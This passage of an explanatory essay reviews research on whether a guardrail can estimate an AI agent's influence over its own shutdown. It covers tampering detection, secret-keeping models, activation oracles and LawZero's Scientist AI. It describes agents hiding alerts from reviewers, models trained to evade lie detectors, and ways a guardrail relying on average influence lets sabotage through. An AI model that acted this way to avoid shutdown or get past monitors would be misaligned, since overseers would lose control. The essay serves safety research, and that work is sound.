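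The detection methods could learn from a trusted set of simple cases without tampering and a larger, untrusted set without true labels. One method trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, then used it to score cases where they all indicated success. A method did well if it ranked real successes above faked ones.

The results varied by dataset. On the vault programs, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the true labels. On the stories, the probe for signs of tampering did best but scored far below the nearly perfect result possible with true labels. On a third dataset, about whether programs that pass their tests are correct, no method beat the simple baselines.

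### Why tampering might be easier to detect

Roger and colleagues speculate that tampering may be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general, partly because failed attempts can leave evidence. For example, if an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will conflict. A model that predicts the footage may represent the possibility of such a conflict even when it expects the tampering to succeed, and researchers could use a probe to look for that representation.

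The other reason draws on ARC's work on anomaly detection. In an honest case the measurements agree because the diamond is there, but in a faked one something else makes them agree. A model may therefore predict the same readings in different ways in the two cases.

Applying this to shutdown is an inference. It works best for records of whether the agent stopped, because a power meter can show that a log entry is false. Overseers could stage attempts that falsify the log but not the meter reading, and train a probe on them.

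Records can agree whether or not the agent influences the overseers' decision, which leaves a probe no disagreement to learn from. Suppose the agent moves the alerts. If the strictest reviewer finds them anyway, the move hasn't influenced her, but no records conflict. If she doesn't find them, the records are still consistent, and they are also accurate, because the system sent the alerts, the dashboard worked, and the overseers did decide to let the agent continue.

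The second reason applies better here. In an ordinary month, the overseers let the agent continue because they read the alerts and saw nothing serious. After the move, they may let it continue because one of them missed the alerts. Somebody could check for this by asking each overseer, after the decision, to list the month's faults. The lists would show who had missed the alerts, but they wouldn't reveal a fault that only the agent knew about.

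Roger and colleagues also point out that their methods can check an action before anyone carries it out, as a guardrail must, because they don't need the final measurements. But the researchers expect overseers to judge concrete, short-term results, probably within a week in most cases, and a misleading report might not affect a decision until the next month's review. They also didn't test their methods on an AI trained to avoid detection.

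### Models that keep secrets

Later, researchers trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gives hints about a secret word but never states it. Another tailors its advice to the user's gender but claims not to know it. A third follows an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, but never reveals the instruction.

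A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and it succeeded if it guessed correctly or, for the encoded instruction, if one of its five guesses was a close match. The experimenters deliberately chose an auditor that couldn't decode Base64, so its position was similar to that of an estimator that has the agent's logs but can't interpret them.

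The most effective methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, the experimenters wrote the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method and a similar one recovered the user's gender and the encoded instruction over 90% of the time, but nearly every method failed to recover the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

Methods that read activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret. If the same is true of questions about shutdown, activations recorded while the agent planned an action might be more useful to an estimator than those recorded while it answered questions about the action.

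An artificial secret may be easier to extract than a real one. Cywiński and colleagues found that narrow training left strong traces in their first secret-word models, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically good, so they had to mix unrelated conversations into the training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided this problem by using Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. They asked the models 90 questions, for which they had collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

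Over ten answers to each question, the smaller of the two main models revealed 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73%. The training didn't contain these facts, so they must have been in the model already. But no method removed all the falsehoods, and some of the most effective methods seemed to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest.

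The models were also good at recognising their own false answers when the experimenters presented the answers as another model's work. When the experimenters instead asked the smaller model whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Khullar and colleagues likewise found that models judged their own code more accurately in a fresh conversation.

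An estimator could therefore start by asking a fresh copy of the agent about the proposed action, but it is doubtful how much this would help. People have written about the censored facts in many texts, whereas no text describes how an agent's next action would affect a particular group of reviewers. Roger and colleagues expect that when a model knows more than people do, prompting it will tend to elicit what people would believe.

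### Questioning the activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to take activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in predicting the text before or after a passage. They then tested the oracles on secret-keeping models that were not used in the training.

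The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Methods that use only a model's text did better than the oracle in one of the three settings. The oracle was also often wrong, and it gave an answer even when it had little evidence.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) improved the oracles' training, but their answers still include made-up details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. This raised accuracy on the secret word from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer that could be kept. A guardrail could treat such an answer as an alarm, but if the same rate held for shutdown, the guardrail would have no usable answer for about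 four actions in five.

Some oracles also tend to answer "no" whatever the question. When Bauer and colleagues asked one whether a model was telling its user what he wanted to hear, its answers were right only half the time. But when they ranked the cases by how strongly the oracle favoured "yes" over "no", the ranking scored 0.83. A guardrail that relied on such an oracle's yes-or-no answer to "Will this action make shutdown less likely?" might therefore approve every action.

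An oracle can also appear to recover a model's hidden knowledge when it is only reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. Those answers would not help an estimator that already has the text.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, takes a different approach, based on a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and looks for signs of recognition. For a multiple-choice question, the method calculates

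recognition of an option = x · w

where x is the model's activations at the end of that option. The direction w comes from questions the model answers correctly, and is the average difference between its activations for the right option and for the wrong ones. The option with the highest score is the one the model appears to recognise.

When prompts told eight models to conceal what they knew, the method found the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it was right 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It can therefore help distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't have it. For example, an estimator could give the agent a list of reviewers and look for the one the agent recognises as never opening the new dashboard, but this works only if someone thinks to ask that question.

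The method failed against a model that Dingeto trained to evade it. Recognition fell to the same level as on questions the model couldn't answer, although the model could still use the knowledge. An agent trained against a guardrail that uses such a readout might learn to evade it in the same way.

### When nobody has hidden a fact

The evaluation-conditioned training of Harris and colleagues is meant to address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but their experiments don't test whether a model will reveal a hidden fact. In the test on sums, they gave the model descriptions of how generously the evaluator would reward it for wrongly agreeing with the user. As a control, they shuffled the descriptions to no longer match the rewards. The model then accepted 47.6% of wrong answers, about as many as with no description, so the improvement they found depended on accurate descriptions.

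In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles and then asked it for unbiased ones. Labelling each training article with its slant raised the even-handedness of the results from 49.8% to 64.8%. But the model had scored 82.0% before training on any slanted articles, so the labels recovered less than half of the loss. For shutdown, the agent would have to imagine an evaluator who knew facts that none of its trainers knew, which seems much harder than imagining a less biased one.

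A model may also fail to report something it has no reason to hide. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 models while they were still writing. The probabilities each model gave to the following words showed that it had registered the change, but almost none of the models reported any tampering. Those that mentioned something odd explained it innocently, for example as a typo. An agent could likewise use information about its reviewers to choose its actions but be unable to state that information when asked, even if training had made it honest.

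### A direct test for shutdown influence

None of these experiments asked a model how its actions would affect its own shutdown. In a fair test, the experimenters would know the agent's true influence over its shutdown, and the agent would have information about it that the estimator lacks. The experiment with the encoded instruction is the closest template for such a test.

To know the true influence, the experimenters would have to run the same review with and without the action. They can't do this with people, but they could with simulated reviewers. In the simplest version, each reviewer is a short program that uses the probabilities from the earlier example of three reviewers. The experimenters then know that hiding the alerts from the strictest reviewer has an influence of exactly −0.08, as calculated in that example.

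Language models would make more realistic reviewers, but the experimenters would have to estimate the influence from repeated runs. A thousand runs with the action and a thousand without it would measure an influence of −0.08 to within about 0.02. Judging actions near a threshold of 0.01 might require accuracy to within 0.004, which would take more than 40,000 runs of each kind.

The agent could learn the strictest reviewer's habits from logs in a code that the estimator can't read. The experimenters should check that the agent uses this information, for example by seeing whether its plans change when her habits do. They should also check that the estimator gives a figure near 0.098 on its own. In most cases, the same proposal should be harmless because she does open the new dashboard. Otherwise, an estimator could get a perfect score by labeling every proposal influential.

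The people training the agent to report should see the true answers only for easy cases, such as those where each reviewer has a separate account. The test cases would use shared accounts and mislead the trainers. The agent's answers on the test cases would then show whether the training had produced an honest reporter or an evaluation simulator.

The test is worth running on three versions of the agent: one with nothing to gain from staying on, one that gains more the longer it runs, and one trained to defeat the method under test. If the method fails even on the first, that agent is probably unable to report its influence rather than unwilling. The experimenters would also want to know whether the agent realised the reviews were simulated, since it might answer more honestly in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one way to check, by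 giving an activation oracle the model's activations and asking whether the model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment.

The score should reflect how many influential actions get past the guardrail, because a probe with a good average can still miss many of them. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 similar-looking actions influence shutdown. Suppose a probe ranks the actions as well as the best probe in the Alice and Bob experiment, which scored 0.79, and its readings for influential and harmless actions follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the guardrail is set to block a tenth of the harmless actions, it will miss about 28 of the 50 influential ones. With a score of 0.99, it would still miss about one.

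A harder version would test whether a method can recover a concept the estimator lacks, not just a fact. The experimenters could write a reviewer program that misses faults only under one combination of layout, timing and wording, and let the agent discover that combination over thousands of simulated reviews. The estimator would see only which pages the reviewer opened. Because the experimenters wrote the rule, they could check whether the method recovered it, even if the agent had no words for it.

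## Can an estimator be safe without learning everything the agent knows?

A guardrail could do without the agent's hidden knowledge if it could detect when it had too little information to approve an action. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that a predictor could be safe in this way. He treats the predictor as a classifier that labels a statement true if it gives the statement a probability close to 1, false if the probability is close to 0, and unknown otherwise. He expects the "true" and "false" labels to be reliable given enough data and computing power. The predictor may label a statement "unknown" even when it could have classified it as true or false, for instance because it has learned to report only what people could deduce.

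If the predictor wrongly answers "unknown" when asked whether an action is harmless, the guardrail blocks the action and the company loses some useful work. Wrongly answering "true" is much worse, because the overseers may lose control. Bengio accepts the first kind of error and tries to make the second rare. He says that this doesn't solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but that it is enough for safety.

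His argument is about a predictor that withholds some of what it knows. In the dashboard example, the agent knows something the predictor doesn't, so even a predictor that reported everything it knew would leave that out.

### Learning from claims without believing them

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, calls the design Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe how to train it in their 2026 paper on the disinterested predictor. Like the shutdown log, the training data distinguish "X is true" from "someone wrote X", so if a reviewer writes "I read all the alerts", the data record only that she wrote it.

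Whether she read them becomes a latent variable, which the predictor has to infer. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for her message. Its proposals must include her claim, "she read all the alerts", and may include others, such as "she thinks the old dashboard still shows every alert". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements explain the records.

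Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 0.70 that the reviewer read the alerts. The probability that she would write the message is 0.9 if she had read them and 0.6 if she hadn't, so the message raises the figure only to 0.78. The access log then shows that the reviewers' shared account opened the dashboard only while she was off duty. If that is 15 times as likely when she hasn't read the alerts, the figure falls to 0.19. A model trained to imitate people would learn mainly that reviewers tend to write that they have read everything.

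Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to rely on facts about the world because one fact can explain many records. For example, the fact that the reviewer never opens the dashboard would explain the log, her slow replies and her surprise when a customer mentions a fault. They present this expectation as an assumption that experiments should test. They also assume that the predictor will interpret "she read the alerts" as people do, even though its training data contain few verified facts about what people read or think.

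In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the verified facts are mainly meant to teach the predictor what a plain statement of fact looks like, so that people can later ask about psychology or politics in the same form. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine this working well or failing completely. Bengio replied that if it failed, the predictor would give uncertain answers. This is reassuring about safety but less so about usefulness, because shutdown depends on how people behave, and a guardrail with uncertain predictions about people would block most of what an agent proposed.

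### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues give the asymmetry a precise form, which they call epistemic caution. Let Q be the predictor's probability for a statement, P the ideal posterior probability, and ρ a small number that the designers choose. The predictor fails on that statement if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ

A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

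With ρ at 0.1, for example, the predictor fails if it gives "this action disables the off-switch" a probability of 0.03 when the data support 0.20, but not if it answers 0.5 when the data support 0.999, because the definition ignores excessive doubt. A predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would be perfectly cautious, so the paper also requires accuracy.

The proof that training leads to caution assumes that large errors become rare. With ρ at 0.1, every failure involves an error of more than 0.05, so failures then become rare too. But the paper measures the rarity of large errors over the questions that come up in use, and an agent can make large errors common there by seeking out the rare proposals about which the predictor is overconfident. Bengio and colleagues exclude such adversarial queries from their guarantees.

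Caution in this sense also places few limits on ordinary forecasts of shutdown. If the predictor puts the chance of shutdown at 0.098 when the data support 0.02, it has made a serious error, but 0.098 is not close enough to 0 to count as a confident answer when ρ is 0.1.

Bengio therefore changes the question from whether an event will happen to how probable it is. "The overseers will shut the agent down" is uncertain, but "the posterior probability that they will shut it down is between 0.09 and 0.11" is a mathematical claim. The data and the prior determine whether that claim is true, although working out the answer may take an enormous amount of computing. A predictor could thus be confident about the probability while remaining uncertain about the event.

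For shutdown influence, the guardrail compares two probabilities, so its margin must cover the errors in both. If each probability is within 0.001 of its ideal posterior value, their difference is within 0.002 of the ideal difference. With a threshold of 0.01, an estimate below 0.008 therefore ensures that the posterior influence is below the threshold.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

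An accurate predictor could still cause trouble if training rewarded it for what happened after people read its predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a forecaster scored on live events can improve its score by steering them. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of reward with what they call consequence-invariant training. The training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice between saved versions may depend only on a fixed set of past data, not on the observed or predicted effects of the predictor's answers.

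The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training can correct it for misjudging how reviewers would react to a forecast, but must not reward it for getting a convenient reaction.

This rule complicates auditing. The paper explicitly rules out the natural approach of comparing the forecasts from different versions of an estimator with the overseers' decisions after deployment and keeping the most accurate version. A version could do well on that test by making the overseers easier to predict. The overseers may still add the results to the data for a later training run, and they may switch off an estimator that is plainly failing. But if they replace one estimator after another until the forecasts look good, they bring back some of the pressure that the rule was meant to remove.

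The paper also gives a formal version of the condition, based on shuffling possible futures. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and publishing a forecast that it will move up makes an upward move more likely. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true, so a predictor could steer the number while making no errors. An invariant predictor must treat this example and its mirror image, with up and down swapped, alike. If it pushes the number up at −3, it must push it down equally hard at 3. This rules out steering towards 5, which would mean pushing up at both places, but not steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

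The condition gives less protection when the outcomes aren't interchangeable. A permitted shuffle must preserve the probabilities, so "shut down" at 0.10 can't swap with "keep running" at 0.90. Other shuffles might still constrain a predictor that steered towards one of these outcomes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable shuffles exist, but they don't analyse this. They also say the formal condition is difficult to test from a predictor's behaviour.

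### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Removing the reward for steering doesn't guarantee a good predictor, since training might produce a dangerous one by accident. Theorem 5.26 limits the chance of this:

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor is "dangerous" here if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than the limit for a whole deployment. The bound applies at every stage of training.

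The predictors that a network could be before training can be sorted into groups with similar losses, where a predictor's loss measures how far it is from the ideal posterior. R_shell is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors in any group.

Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common. The proof multiplies these two bounds, so at most one in a million is dangerous in any group after training. It then averages over the groups, so the overall chance of a dangerous predictor is also at most one in a million, whichever group training ends up in.

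The paper offers arguments, but no proof, that the factors are small. The theorem requires C_bad to be finite, but it could still be huge. If it were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1 and therefore useless. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice.

They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider need many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires the predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, since real errors wouldn't be independent.

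They expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them if they happened to share some feature that it rewards. Researchers could look for such a coincidence by checking whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, also predict which networks are dangerous. They could also search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

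The argument about coordination is much weaker for shutdown influence, because the agent needs only one wrong approval to move the alerts or disable an off-switch. If one predictor in 100 makes that error, R_shell is about 0.01, and a C_bad of 10 gives a bound of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues list escape from human oversight among the harms that need a coordinated pattern of errors, which seems right for a long campaign of persuasion but not for a single act of sabotage.

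Errors can also share a cause. A predictor that learned to treat a logged visit as proof that she read the alerts would be wrong about every dashboard she ignores, always in the direction that favours approval. That one misunderstanding would produce hundreds of matching errors without any coordination. The paper's appendix allows for something like this, noting that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises.

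A predictor that is harmless on its own can still fail as a guardrail for a separate agent. An untrained network might give every question a probability of about 0.5. Its estimates would then be the same whether an action is taken or withheld, and a guardrail that compares the two would approve everything. In the setting of the theorem this does little harm, because only the network's own useless answers get through. But if the same network guards a capable agent, the agent's sabotage gets through. This requires no coordination by the predictor, because the agent does the planning.

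Among untrained networks, the dangerous share could then be close to 1, which would make R_shell close to 1 and the bound useless. A sharper version in the appendix weights each group by how often training ends up there instead of taking the worst group, so a well-trained predictor might still have a good bound. Someone would have to derive that bound for a predictor that faces an agent, and the paper does not cover the safety of agents built around the predictor.

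### Certainty about an average

Even a perfectly trained predictor, one that matches the ideal posterior, gives each of the 1,000 similar-looking actions the group's average influence of 0.005. The statement "the posterior influence is below 0.01" is therefore certainly true. An honest predictor confirms it, and the guardrail allows the action, even though the agent has picked one whose actual influence is 0.10.

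A predictor that is asked about the posterior can be certain of the average it reports while still being uncertain about the world. The only doubt about its answer is whether it calculated the average correctly, and more computing power reduces that doubt without revealing which actions are influential. The rule of refusing when unsure therefore never applies.

A better question would be how likely it is that this particular action has an influence above 0.01. Compare the 1,000 actions with another group in which every action has the same small influence:

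| | Every action has an influence of 0.005 | 50 of 1,000 have an influence of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average influence | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Is the average below 0.01? | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that a given action's influence is above 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Largest possible influence | 0.005 | 0.10 |

A guardrail that uses only the average treats the two groups alike. One that blocks any action with more than a 0.01 chance of exceeding the threshold would approve the group on the left and block the group on the right. A guardrail that uses the highest influence under any credible theory can have the same effect. Blocking the group on the right also blocks its 950 harmless actions.

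The Explainer could help measure the spread. If it proposed the statement "the strictest reviewer never opens the new dashboard", the scaffold could calculate the influence of moving the alerts once assuming the statement is true and once assuming it is false. It would get 0.08 and 0, and could keep both figures. This would extend the paper's method, which uses the Explainer's statements to improve a single averaged probability.

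It would also depend on the Explainer proposing the right statement. If the agent has learned a pattern of layout, timing and wording that nobody has described, the Explainer may propose nothing close to it. The calculated influences would then all be small, and the narrow spread would look like good evidence that the action was safe.

None of this contradicts the theorem. Bengio and colleagues exclude from its scope harm from honest mistakes caused by missing data, and they say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. But missing data cause most of the difficulty in measuring shutdown influence.

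### Does safety require a solution to ELK?

Friedl and colleagues say in one sentence, without a separate proof, that their impossibility results also apply to Scientist AI. They refer to a 2025 description of the design. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and LawZero's 2026 paper.

They would argue that training does not favor a predictor that learns what is true over one that learns what the people who prepared the data would have marked as verified. Both predictors give the same answers on every verified record, but their answers can differ on whether a reviewer noticed an alert, because nobody could have verified that.

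LawZero's best reply is that training does favor reading a claim as "X is true" over reading it as "someone would have marked X as verified", because the predictor must also explain millions of unverified claims, and the first reading should explain them better. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden second meaning would lengthen the predictor's account of the world, so it would have to explain more to make up for the added length. It would also have to stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Their objective also has a single best solution, the ideal posterior, whereas the impossibility theorem assumes that training does not favor any one of the predictors that do equally well.

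That reply has some force, but it shifts the problem to what the statements mean. The ideal posterior for "she noticed the alert" is useful only if those words refer to her noticing it. The paper assumes that they will, given enough varied data. If "noticed the alert" and "opened the page" coincide in nearly all the records, the data give the predictor little basis for distinguishing them. Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor should treat this ambiguity as uncertainty, which would make the guardrail more conservative, but whether a trained network does so is an empirical question.

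Bengio names this as a part of the programme that could prove hard. Asked what might go wrong, he said that the meaning of a latent variable might drift, and that he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare the predictor's use of words with that of an ordinary language model. These would catch large drift, but an ordinary model may itself fail to distinguish what happened from what people would report.

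The impossibility theorems have their own limits here because they concern single best guesses, while the predictor gives probabilities. They also assume a shared set of variables, so they don't deal with drifting meanings either.

Friedl and colleagues prove that certain kinds of training can't guarantee an honest system, while Bengio and colleagues claim only that a dangerous predictor is very unlikely, so both can be right. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network may contain beliefs it can't express in words. But they argue that a hidden goal in the network would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or produce many coordinated errors, which they consider rare.

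This works better against a predictor that is scheming than against one that has misunderstood, such as an evaluation simulator. An evaluation simulator isn't planning anything, so its explanations would look innocent, and its errors would be consistent with each other because they all come from the same wrong idea of what counts as true. Partial elicitation is enough for the guardrail if the predictor can state the facts that matter to shutdown and means the same thing by those statements as the overseers do. The argument for Scientist AI makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it.

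### Using one network for the agent and the guardrail

Bengio doesn't intend the separate guardrail to be the final design. He told 80,000 Hours that an imperfect guardrail is hopeless against a fully adversarial agent. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network that estimates both how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. The designers would keep the agent from optimising hard in areas where the harm estimates are unreliable.

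This could narrow the knowledge gap considerably. If the network learned which reviewers read which dashboards while it was being trained to choose actions, that knowledge would also be available when the scaffold queried the network about shutdown. The designers would also have to give the guardrail everything the agent had observed, or the agent would still have information in its context that the guardrail lacked.

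But sharing a network doesn't ensure that the estimator's answers reflect what the agent knows. The network might use a pattern to choose persuasive wording but be unable to state that pattern when asked about risk. This is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, here within a single system. Bengio says that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantees can be reused for such an agent, but the 2026 paper doesn't cover it, and he expects building the agent to take years rather than months.

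### Cost and timing

One of Wiblin's practical objections in his 80,000 Hours interview with Bengio was that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost, since a company would have to train two models. Bengio agreed, but said that using a full-sized language model as a monitor costs a similar amount. He also thinks a guardrail may need less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. This saving looks doubtful for shutdown influence, since a guardrail trained with less computing power is more likely to know less than the agent.

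The mathematical guarantees apply only to a predictor trained from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper and might still make it more honest, but the guarantees would no longer apply. Bengio accepts losing them in early versions because he wants a plan that yields something useful whenever time runs out, starting with a rough guardrail and adding stronger assurances later.

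The strongest objection is that a company with few safety researchers should first assign them to patching today's systems. Wiblin says many safety researchers reason that if patching cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it is worth four times as much as going from 10% to zero. Bengio answers that companies can pursue both approaches and that his would cost a fraction of what they spend. He also doubts that patches will keep working as models get better at recognising tests.

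Bengio expects Scientist AI to reason better than today's models, which would give companies a commercial reason to adopt it. Wiblin doubted this because companies would presumably already be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that companies were too busy competing to give a different method much attention. LawZero published the paper in July 2026, so unpublished mathematics no longer explains the lack of investment.

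### What LawZero has built

LawZero's main result so far is theoretical. Its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. It goes further than the paper in one place, calling Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. The theorem doesn't cover a predictor that guards another company's agent.

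By late November 2026, LawZero's publicly listed research consisted of overviews of the design and one experiment on existing language models. The experimenters disturbed the activations of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. The result is relevant to whether models can tell that someone is training them, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI method.

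Bengio described two sets of planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger model and measure how honesty and ability change as training continues. In early work, even a little fine-tuning on anything lowered the benchmark scores of most open models. Bengio suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether the new method reduces real ability.

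At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio thinks a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions, and a full-sized model trained from scratch would cost billions. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems as the first use.

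The planned comparisons would show whether the training makes a model more honest about the information it has. To learn whether the training also produces a good estimator of shutdown influence, LawZero would have to test the predictor on an agent that has information the predictor lacks, and count how many influential actions the predictor confidently approves.
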